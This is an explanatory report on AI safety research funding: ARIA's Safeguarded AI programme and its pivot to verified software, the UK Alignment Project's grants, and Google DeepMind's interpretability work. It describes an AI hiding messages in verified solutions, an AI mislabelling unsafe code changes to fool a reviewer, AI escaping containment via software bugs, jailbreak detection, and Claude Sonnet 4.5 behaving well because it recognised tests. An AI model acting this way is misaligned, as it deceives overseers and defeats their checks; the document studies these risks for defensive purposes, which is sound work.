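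In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann accepted that the guarantees apply to a model, not the world, but replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true and useful without giving the exact temperature. The proof requires a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that allows everything the real system might do and probably more. The cautious grid model is closer to this than the first one. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has since joined ARIA's programme team, added that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero.

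A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find sound approximations tight enough to be useful. Finding them is the real difficulty, because it is easy to make a model safe by assuming the worst about everything, but the AI may then be unable to do anything worthwhile. The commenter also thought that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests.

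The disagreement was sharper over biology. Dickson thought predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which suggests how hard it would be to measure a whole body as the starting point for a simulation. Ammann replied that a cautious test could check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This would rule out some useful gene therapies but wouldn't require simulating a body. She conceded that her full scheme was too hard for current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the biological knowledge such proposals need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

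Dickson also asked how anybody could know that a given machine was the one described in the proof. Ammann proposed using cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. This could work for a computer chip or a program, but in 2026 she still listed it as an open problem for the programme.

Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but he thought writing the models and specifications would be harder. He expected major help with that only from superintelligence, by which time it would be too late. Ammann expected help much sooner, from AI assistants that draft models and suggest counterexamples while people check the results.

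In her reply, she also narrowed the claim, saying that guaranteed safe AI suited fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but was not promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet she aimed it at AI systems that might be too dangerous to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could soundly model that.

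Her design avoids the problem by keeping such an AI away from people and accepting only solutions that a verifier can check. A clever AI might still hide a message in its solution, for example in the order it switches on power stations. Ammann would therefore also require a proof that no other solution meets the requirements. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or refuse, so it controls at most one bit of information.

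This is a reasonable defence for a limited class of tasks. The commenter wanted to know what share of economically valuable work belongs to that class. The answer also mattered for Dalrymple's political plan, which assumed that restricted AI could deliver at least 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Dickson is probably right about chatbots and viruses for the foreseeable future, but neither side's arguments settle whether the method would work on a grid, which ARIA had planned to test.

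### "What if we just stop it right now?"

ARIA planned the machine-learning competition in two phases. In the first, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One winner would then receive £18 million.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, describes how Dalrymple called off the second phase shortly before applications closed. The capabilities of the previous four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, as had METR's measurements of AI progress. He now thought general-purpose models would soon provide many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select no winner. The technology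 officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it in a call.

MIRI took four years to reach a similar decision. Here the decision cost little because ARIA had divided the competition into phases. The first phase paid for at most about three person-years of work, and the £18 million was still unspent. The decision was also easier for Dalrymple than closing a laboratory would have been, since no large team depended on the award and the money stayed in his programme, where he redirected it to the tools in Technical Area 1.

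His reason was that ARIA's money would achieve more elsewhere if AI companies were going to develop the same abilities anyway, not that the work had failed. That argument is strong for finding proofs and drafting models, because companies already want AI that is good at mathematics and programming. It is weaker for the machine-learning area's third task, training controllers that a verifier can certify. A better general-purpose model does not automatically produce a neural network whose behaviour on a power grid is easy to prove safe, and companies have less reason to work on that.

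The speed of the decision also carries a risk. According to the published account, a handful of people at ARIA settled the matter in two conversations. This process works well if the director is well informed and willing to abandon his own plan, as Dalrymple was. But a director who was too attached to a plan, or who gave up on one too early, would be just as free to act on that judgment.

### Dropping the physical trials

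The programme next dropped the second phase of its original applications area. In the first phase, it had paid teams to study what users needed and to draft models by hand. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses. In the second phase, the programme would have chosen teams to build verified systems for real cyber-physical operations, in which software controls physical equipment or processes.

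ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains why ARIA cancelled this phase in 2026. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to users than a general-purpose chatbot, but rapid AI progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can be used for both good and harm.) A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI that sits behind it. If anyone can use an equally powerful model without one, a verified grid controller may still help the grid's operator, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere.

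ARIA let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few of them. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had already been helping to run the programme, replaced him as director. ARIA presented this as a planned transition and left the contracts for the tools unchanged. The change of course did not come from a sceptic taking over, since Ammann had publicly defended the original idea against its critics.

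Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, followed in May 2026. She added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which was another political reason for the change. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with its software.

### Which assumptions failed?

| Assumption in the 2024 design | Type | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
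| A specialised team must develop the machine learning | Pace | Abandoned, because ARIA expects frontier models to provide much of it |
| High-risk AI might not become openly available | Politics | False, according to ARIA |
| Governments and companies could agree on gatekeepers in time | Politics | Less likely, according to ARIA |
| One mathematical language can describe very different systems | Mathematics | Untested |
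| Proofs can cover a neural network that runs a complex physical system | Mathematics | Untested at the scale of a real grid |
| Operators would choose verified AI over ordinary AI | Adoption | Untested |

ARIA's reasons for changing course did not include any mathematical result, such as a finding that world models were impossible to write or that proofs about neural networks were too hard to find. Someone who gave the mathematics a 10% chance of working in 2024 therefore has little reason to change that estimate because of the pivot. Success would now be less valuable, though, because the mathematics was supposed to lead to an agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time.

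The theoretical work continues. In June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the tools listed 22 theory projects, which are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. Most are on category theory, probability or the logic of programs. One belongs to Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesianism came out of MIRI's circle. It deals with the problem raised by the forecast error in the grid example, how to reason about a range of possibilities without assigning probabilities within it.

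Ammann hopes this work will produce something like the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea that underlies most business databases. She plans a database for AI agents that would accept a new claim only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents could build on one another's work without trusting one another. But she writes that finding an explicit proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be feasible. Her alternative is to train a second network to act as a certificate, like the danger score above, and check the certificate. Without the physical trials, the programme may end before anyone tries this on a system of realistic size, so the disagreement between Dickson and his critics could remain unresolved when it ends.

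### HACMS: a precedent for the new plan

The new plan's approach has a better record than the old one's. About a decade ago, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs from the software of real vehicles. Verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, then withstood sustained attacks by professionals on several systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so the agency knows this precedent unusually well and may be inclined to favour it.

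HACMS showed that proofs about software can hold up against determined attackers, but it is not evidence that people can prove things about weather, patients or electricity demand. The proofs protected the helicopter's software from intruders and did not establish that the helicopter would fly safely. Dickson drew the same distinction about the Mars rover.

The method also required a lot of labour. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or some 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proofs have tended to become disproportionately harder as systems grow.

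ARIA is betting that AI will remove this obstacle. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which ordinary language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed to make such proofs easy, but on only 44% in Verus, a system for the widely used language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for general mathematics. Models have become more capable since then. But the benchmark supplies the specifications, so it measures only the part of the work that Dickson already expected AI to do well. ARIA also needs AI to help with specifications for large existing programs, where it is often unclear what the software is supposed to do.

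### Does verified software still address the original risk?

Before the programme had fully changed course, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall, meaning one with a proof of correctness. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet. Such a firewall could protect these connections from attackers, including AI systems.

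In the earlier example of the small grid, a verified firewall could stop an intruder from exploiting a software bug to shut down both power stations. It would not stop an authorised AI from holding too little reserve, because those orders would arrive through the proper channel. The original gatekeeper was meant to check the AI's decisions, whereas the new tools mostly check the software around it.

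That still covers part of the danger, because an AI system might have to exploit bugs to seize control of infrastructure, copy itself to other computers or escape from a restricted environment. ARIA's targets include the software that runs AI models and barriers that contain AI agents. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis had also counted defence against rogue AI as an eventual use of verified systems, so the programme has kept this aim while giving up on controlling AI through gatekeepers. Ammann also favours proofs over ordinary bug-hunting because a tool that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, while a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind helps only the defender.

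Verified software would not prevent much of the danger. ARIA excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical leaks of information from its definition of "pure cyber" attacks. It estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost. Verified software also would not stop an AI from designing a pathogen, manipulating its users or misusing powers that people had given it. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but that it was "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

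His judgement seems right if AI safety means making AI systems do what people intend. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, since the tools are more useful if the AI agents using them cooperate. The new programme therefore relies partly on other researchers solving the problem that the gatekeeper was supposed to contain.

Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models, since a proof checker is less likely than a set of tests to accept a wrong answer. That would spread the tools quickly, but it could also have the downside of making frontier models better at reasoning in general.

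### What would be left if the larger goal fails?

Ammann describes three ways the programme could have an effect. These are her main goals, but each would still have some value if verification never extends to AI in the physical world.

The direct route is through the verified systems that ARIA's teams build. A verified component that protects many devices would be useful even if every ambitious theory in the programme failed. This route is the safest fallback and the easiest to measure, but also the furthest from the original aim.

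The second route is for other people to use the open-source tools. If proofs became much easier to produce, companies and researchers could apply them to systems that ARIA never funded, and Ammann expects the most important uses to appear after the programme closes. But she has not yet settled who will maintain the tools once ARIA's money runs out, and without maintenance they would lose much of their value within a few years.

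Finally, working examples could change what engineers, regulators and AI developers believe is possible. This benefit comes closest to the scientific consensus hoped for in 2024, but it depends on the direct route succeeding first. If the teams produce nothing that impresses outsiders, few people will change their minds and there will be less reason to adopt the tools. Adding the three benefits together as if they were independent would therefore exaggerate the fallback value.

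### The awards and the 2027 deadline

ARIA set aside £20 million for the cybersecurity projects, which now form Technical Area 2. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified software, and one independent "red team" with £2–3 million to attack it. By October 2026 it was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Eight blue teams at £2.5 million each would leave nothing for a red team, so ARIA must have counted the red team among the eight, made smaller awards or found more money.

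ARIA may fund more proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice listed 31 October as the next date for proposals. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still invited applications in quarterly rounds, though ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody in a given round or to close the call early.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. A break-in is an observable failure, so ARIA has a much clearer success criterion than any that Timaeus's funders published. Surviving the week of attacks is weaker evidence of success, even though the attackers can see the whole development process. A team could also keep passing by choosing easy targets, so ARIA has to approve each target.

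Results from the programme's main tools are harder to find. Ammann's thesis describes in detail what the tools should do but reports no measurements of how well they work. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for them, so any further results during the programme depend on the existing teams.

The cybersecurity projects must finish by the end of November 2027 and the whole programme by the end of that year. A team that started on 1 September 2026 has time for eight cycles, while one with the minimum ten months has time for five. ARIA says the ultimate test of success is adoption by operators of critical infrastructure and similar users, who rarely replace important software within a year. When the funding ends, ARIA will probably know whether its teams can build software that resists attack, but not yet whether anyone will depend on it.

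## The UK Alignment Project: spreading money across theory and experiment

The Alignment Project, to which ARIA also contributes, has spread its money across many separate ideas, whereas ARIA committed a larger sum, £59 million, to a single programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the fund in July 2025. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* named the first 60 winners and put the total funding at £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*. The average was about £450,000, though some of that may be computing credits rather than cash.

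### Who paid

| Type of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropies, investors and research organisations | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |

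The fund started with £15 million (roughly $20 million), which was already large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, not counting its other spending on AI safety.

In November, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote in an appeal for donors that his team had found about 100 very promising proposals but still needed another £13–17 million to fund them (Irving 2025). By February, AISI had raised another £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the fund's final total.

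OpenAI wanted to fund work that would still be useful if today's leading approaches failed on more capable systems, Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is close to Christiano's argument for preparing a backup. OpenAI also said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each started as a short expression of interest. AISI researchers, known as Research Sponsors, reviewed these and shortlisted 101. A Sponsor then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that Sponsors could not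 sit on the final panel because they might argue for projects they had helped to write.

The first stage therefore eliminated far more ideas than the second, and the original timetable allowed only a week for it. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand a single agenda. Giving 800 applications that much attention would take more than 40 years of full-time work. A fund like this has to rely on quick judgements, which probably favour theoretical ideas that an expert can grasp from a few paragraphs.

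### How the criteria treat a theorem

AISI said that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits. But a proposal had to pass all five criteria in AISI's *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a team likely to deliver. If a proposal had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would pass all five 59% of the time. With only a 40% chance on feasibility, its overall chance would fall to 26%, even if the idea were original. In the S-Process that helped fund Timaeus, by contrast, one enthusiastic recommender could be enough to secure funding.

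Innovation is the easiest criterion for theorists to meet, since AISI wanted work that went beyond incremental improvements. Relevance is harder because they have to connect their mathematics to a well-defined safety problem. The team criterion could exclude some of the newcomers the fund hoped to attract. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject, but AISI told applicants they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field.

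To be judged feasible, a proposal needs clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and a realistic plan for achieving them within the budget and timetable. A mathematician can't promise to prove a theorem by a set date, but can promise to study special cases or look for counterexamples. Requiring such a plan favours problems that are already partly understood. ARC could have written a convincing two-year plan for its theorem about random networks, but would have found it much harder to write one for trained networks, which matter more for safety.

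To be actionable, research needs tangible outputs and a path to practical use, policy or safer AI development. AISI accepts papers as outputs, so a proof in a journal can meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet. *Logical Induction* might have failed it, because the paper describes its algorithm as not meant for practical use. A theorem about how much data a developer must collect would have a much better chance.

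The payment rules also suit experiments better than proofs. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it paid for them directly. Grantees normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless there is a good reason. A failed proof would presumably count as a good reason, but a cautious university might still prefer to propose a safer project. Each project does have agreed outcomes that AISI checks at the end, which is more than most of Timaeus's funders published.

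### What the fund pays for

AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* starts with information theory and concentrates on areas that AISI thinks the safety community underrates. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) said that a core aim of the fund was to bring in more experts in complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the fund, argues on AISI's website that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure.

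One question for economists builds on a 2011 model by Kamenica and Gentzkow, in which a sender chooses what to reveal to manipulate a receiver. Suppose 30% of the code changes an AI proposes are safe, and a reviewer accepts any change with at least a 50% chance of being safe. If the AI labels every change honestly, the reviewer accepts 30%. If it labels all the safe changes and an equal number of unsafe ones "safe", the reviewer accepts 60%, half of which are unsafe. This happens even if the reviewer knows exactly how the AI chooses its labels. AISI wants to know whether limits on the form of the message could give the AI a reason to reveal more.

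On the empirical side, researchers build monitors that try to catch an AI system's harmful actions. According to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had such defences when AISI began this work, so one team simulated them and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check actions after the model has taken them, and few theoretical results have reached developers that quickly.

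AISI's announcement describes three of the 60 projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. The announcement does not divide the 60 between theory and experiment. The table classifies a project as mainly theoretical if its main planned output is a mathematical result or model, and as mainly empirical if that output is a working system or a measurement. A mixed project develops a theory and plans to test it on trained networks.

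| Project | Main planned output | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | An economic framework for the rules, incentives and memory of AI systems | Mainly theoretical |
| Van Roy | A general model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Mainly theoretical |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | An account of the data needed to learn honest human preferences | Mainly theoretical |
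| Silverstein and Ganguli | A more predictable optimiser, tested at scale | Mixed |
| LawZero | An AI system that checks its own hypotheses and tracks the reliability of its sources | Mainly empirical |

Three of the five projects are mainly theoretical, but we can't infer much about the other 55 from this, because AISI chose its examples to show the fund's range and the Stanford department named only projects involving its own staff. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the fund's expert advisers. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

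### An optimiser with a known distribution

A network trained from two random starting points may learn two different solutions, and researchers usually cannot calculate beforehand how likely each one is. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Its results should follow a known probability distribution.

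Ordinary gradient descent is like a ball sliding downhill through mud until it stops in a hollow. With an energy-conserving optimiser, the ball rolls without friction, so it speeds up on low ground, slows down on high ground and keeps moving. If its path is chaotic enough to explore everywhere its energy allows, a property called mixing, the laws of mechanics give the chance of finding it in any region, regardless of where it started.

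In the textbook version, with *d* weights, total energy *E* and loss *V*, the chance per unit of volume is proportional to (*E* − *V*)^((*d*−2)/2). Suppose the energy is 1 and two regions of equal volume have losses of 0 and 0.1. With two weights, the exponent is zero, so the regions are equally likely. With 102 weights, the exponent is 50, so the region with the lower loss is (1/0.9)^50, or about 190, times as likely. Practical versions can use other formulas, but if two solutions have equal losses, the one that occupies more volume is still more likely.

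Singular learning theory makes a similar prediction, but only for an ideal Bayesian learner, not for gradient descent. Silverstein and Ganguli's approach would avoid this gap by replacing gradient descent with an optimiser designed to be predictable.

Transformers have a symmetry that is an obstacle to mixing. An attention head scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying the matching entries of two lists, a query and a key, and adding the results. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still 5. In mechanics, a frictionless system with this kind of symmetry conserves a quantity like angular momentum, which keeps the Earth from falling into the Sun. A conserved quantity could similarly keep an energy-conserving optimiser away from good solutions.

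Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) remove the symmetry in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* by adding random biases that stay fixed during training. If the bias adds 1 to the first entry of the query, the original pair scores 8 and the rotated pair scores 4, so the direction now matters. They found the change could substantially improve simple optimisers that need little memory, in some cases enough to match more complex ones. The paper appeared a month before AISI announced the grant, so the grant's counterfactual impact depends on later work.

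The team will test the optimiser at a larger scale and see whether the change to attention speeds up training. It will also study whether developers could use the method to steer a network towards a complex, aligned solution instead of a simpler, misaligned one. Researchers could check the theory by training many networks on a task with two possible solutions, like Timaeus's bracket task, and comparing the predicted and actual frequencies of each solution.

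If the predicted frequencies were wrong, the likely explanation would be that the optimiser does not mix within a practical training time. If they were right but training was slow, the theory would hold, but developers would have little reason to use it. The worst outcome for safety would be an accurate prediction that misaligned solutions occupy most of the volume. The optimiser would then reliably find a misaligned solution, and researchers would know they had to change the data or the network.

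### What data can reveal about preferences

John Duchi's learning theory project with Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari will study what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. The Stanford announcement does not give a method, but a standard model of choice shows why more data alone isn't enough.

In this model, a person picks answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is how much better A seems. Suppose an accurate answer is truly better than a flattering one by 1 point, but flattery makes the other answer seem 1.5 points better than it is. Then *s* is −0.5, and people pick the accurate answer only 38% of the time. They would make the same choices if they truly valued the flattering answer half a point more. A developer who collected a million such comparisons could measure the 38% very precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

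Comparing two equally flattering answers removes the bias. People then pick the more accurate one 73% of the time, and a hundred comparisons can distinguish this from an even split. A useful theorem would establish which kinds of comparison separate real preferences from biases, and how many of each a developer needs. Researchers could test it with simulated people whose preferences they had chosen, then with real people who see the same answers before and after checking the facts.

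A proof that some common type of data can never reveal honest preferences would be a valuable negative result, because developers could stop collecting it for that purpose. Failing to prove anything would teach much less, because AISI would have trouble telling from a final report whether the problem is impossible, needs another five years or needs a different approach. Van Roy's separate project, a general model of misalignment, has a different weakness, because a skilled theorist can nearly always produce a model. The model would also have to predict something that researchers could check on real training runs.

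### The case for 60 small grants

Spreading money widely makes sense if nobody knows which idea is best. Irving writes that his new organisation has no single bet that is "all that likely to work". If each of 60 independent grants had a 2% chance of leading to a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. Small grants also avoid some waste, because a funder usually learns more from the first £450,000 spent on a new idea than from the last £450,000 of a £27 million programme.

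The projects are not fully independent, though, because powerful AI could arrive before any of them can affect it. A 50% chance of that would cut the 70% to 35%, and more grants of the same kind would not remove the shared risk.

The fund attracted new people, including prominent economists and statisticians who could bring students and colleagues with them. If these researchers stay in the field, the grants would be useful even if the ideas they funded failed. Some of the professors might have done similar work without the money. The published criteria did not require applicants to show that their work depended on it, whereas AISI's smaller Challenge Fund sought research that would not otherwise happen, according to AISI's *Grants*. The winners came from 8 countries and were less geographically diverse than the applicants, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s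 international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### Too small and too short?

If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the average grant pays for three years of one person's work, which is enough to test an idea but not to build a theory. Timaeus launched in October 2023, so a 24-month grant starting then would have ended shortly before it published its first patterning experiments and almost a year before the test on a reward model. ARC took four years to get from cumulant propagation to strong results on random networks.

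The calculation above changes if the work needs a decade. If a two-year grant has only a 0.1% chance of producing a breakthrough, 60 of them have a combined chance of about 6%, so a single £27 million programme with a 10% chance would be the better bet. Timaeus shows that a series of short grants can also support a long programme, but only if funders keep renewing them.

Irving and several colleagues have since left AISI to found Resolution with researchers from Timaeus. Its $160 million grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution also plans a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, but inside one organisation. Its founders argue that groups which exchange ideas only every six months will have few chances to build on each other's work if superintelligence is a few years away. A large organisation can also share the cost of security and of AI systems that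 automate research.

This is a strong argument if the ideas depend on one another, as singular learning theory and research on supervising AI may. But teams that share a leader and a funder are more likely to make the same mistakes, and Resolution's founders acknowledge that they will have to resist a pull towards uniformity. They also do not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Small grants are better for finding new people and ideas, and a large organisation for developing the few that work.

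### The missing second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government both said a second round would open that summer. But by August, AISI had written on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason. It said it expected to run other academic grant programmes, but did not name any.

Staffing may explain the missing round, because Irving and his colleagues left the team that had run the fund. Irving says he left AISI for family reasons, and nobody has publicly connected the departures with the missing round. But each of the 101 shortlisted teams in the first round needed weeks of an expert's time, so losing senior researchers would have made another round harder to run. The funding shortfall in November 2025 may also have been a reason.

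The Challenge Fund offered at most £200,000 per project, less than half the Alignment Project's average grant. Resolution has promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. Neither would obviously replace the funding of a theorist whose two-year grant runs out in early 2028 with a promising proof unfinished. Irving told Tom Reed in an interview that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. On that forecast, a theorist who spent a year looking for new money could lose a third or more of the time left.

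## Google DeepMind's interpretability team: the case for empirical work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda and funded by Google, tries to learn within two weeks whether a research direction is working, whereas two years is a short time for a theorist. The team adopted this pace after spending much of 2024 on a more ambitious goal, with disappointing results.

### What the team first hoped for

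The ambitious version of interpretability research aims to reverse-engineer a network almost completely, as an engineer might recover a program's design from its machine code. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described superposition as the first obstacle to overcome. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps to represent several unrelated features.

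A network can represent three features with two neurons by giving each feature its own direction, such as (1, 0) for French text, (−0.5, 0.87) for computer code and (−0.5, −0.87) for anger. The first neuron has the value −0.5 for both code and anger, so a researcher can't distinguish them from that neuron alone.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to convert this activity into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the original numbers from the list. In the example, the code feature at strength 1 gives (−0.5, 0.87). Code at strength 2 with French and anger each at strength 1 gives the same numbers, because the three directions cancel out at equal strengths. Training penalises the number of active features, so the SAE should use code alone.

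If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked on real models, researchers could read any activity inside those models as a short list of concepts. In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's team were to study the basic properties of SAEs and scale them to larger models.

### The 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features against it. The team had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations and how few features they used. It later admitted that it did not know what a lower but non-zero reconstruction error meant.

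In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested SAEs on an ordinary task, reasoning that SAEs should already help with some task of this kind if they were ever going to explain models. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even if the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

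The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high. The team expected a probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and a detector based on a few meaningful SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The model was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each score in the table is the share of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in which the detector ranks the harmful one higher. The SAE scores are the plain probe's scores minus the reported losses.

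| Input to the linear probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activity | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Activity as rebuilt by the original SAE | 0.998 | About 0.95 |
| Activity as rebuilt by an SAE with extra training on chats | 0.998 | About 0.96 |

On the new prompts, the plain probe ranked about one pair in 1,000 wrongly. With the activity rebuilt by the SAEs, it ranked 40 to 50 pairs in 1,000 wrongly, so the SAEs were losing information the probe needed.

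Detectors that used SAE features directly also did worse than the probe. A single feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extra training on chats closed only about half of the gap.

The SAEs did help the team clean the data by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) showed that simpler methods could find similar flaws. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so its support is not fully independent.

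Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs were poor or the model has no simple feature for harmful intent. They would not have changed direction because of this one task, but other researchers had also reported disappointing results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the team stopped prioritizing SAE research. It still recommends SAEs for exploration, when researchers do not know what they are looking for and so cannot train a probe to find it.

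### The pragmatic programme

By July 2025 Nanda no longer hoped for a full account of a network. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, summarises his view as being that it would help to detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, provided other methods filled the gaps. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this change of mind into a programme:

1. Choose a problem that someone must solve for advanced AI to go well.
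2. Find a proxy task, which is a measurable version of the problem in a current model.
3. Try the cheapest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent a new one only if they fail.
4. Set a time limit. If an exploratory project has not led to a proxy task by then, extend it once at most.

The team's main example is a project at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The long-term problem is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, and the proxy task was to suppress this behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

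Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector, which researchers make by giving a model two contrasting prompts, recording its internal activity for each and subtracting one from the other. If the activity were (3, 1) for a prompt that resembled a test and (1, 1) for one that did not, the difference of (2, 0) would be a rough direction for "this is a test". Lindsey's team subtracted such a vector from the model's activity during the alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

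The 8% might not be the true rate. If the vector also contained something related to ethics, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers must check for it. They could subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

The project also did not follow the programme's steps. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not as a guide, and another project he supervised needed a month or two of loose exploration before it found anything. The DeepMind team replies that his group gets early access to new models, where there is more to find by chance. Even so, the example supports checking a finding against a measurable task more than it supports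 choosing the task first.

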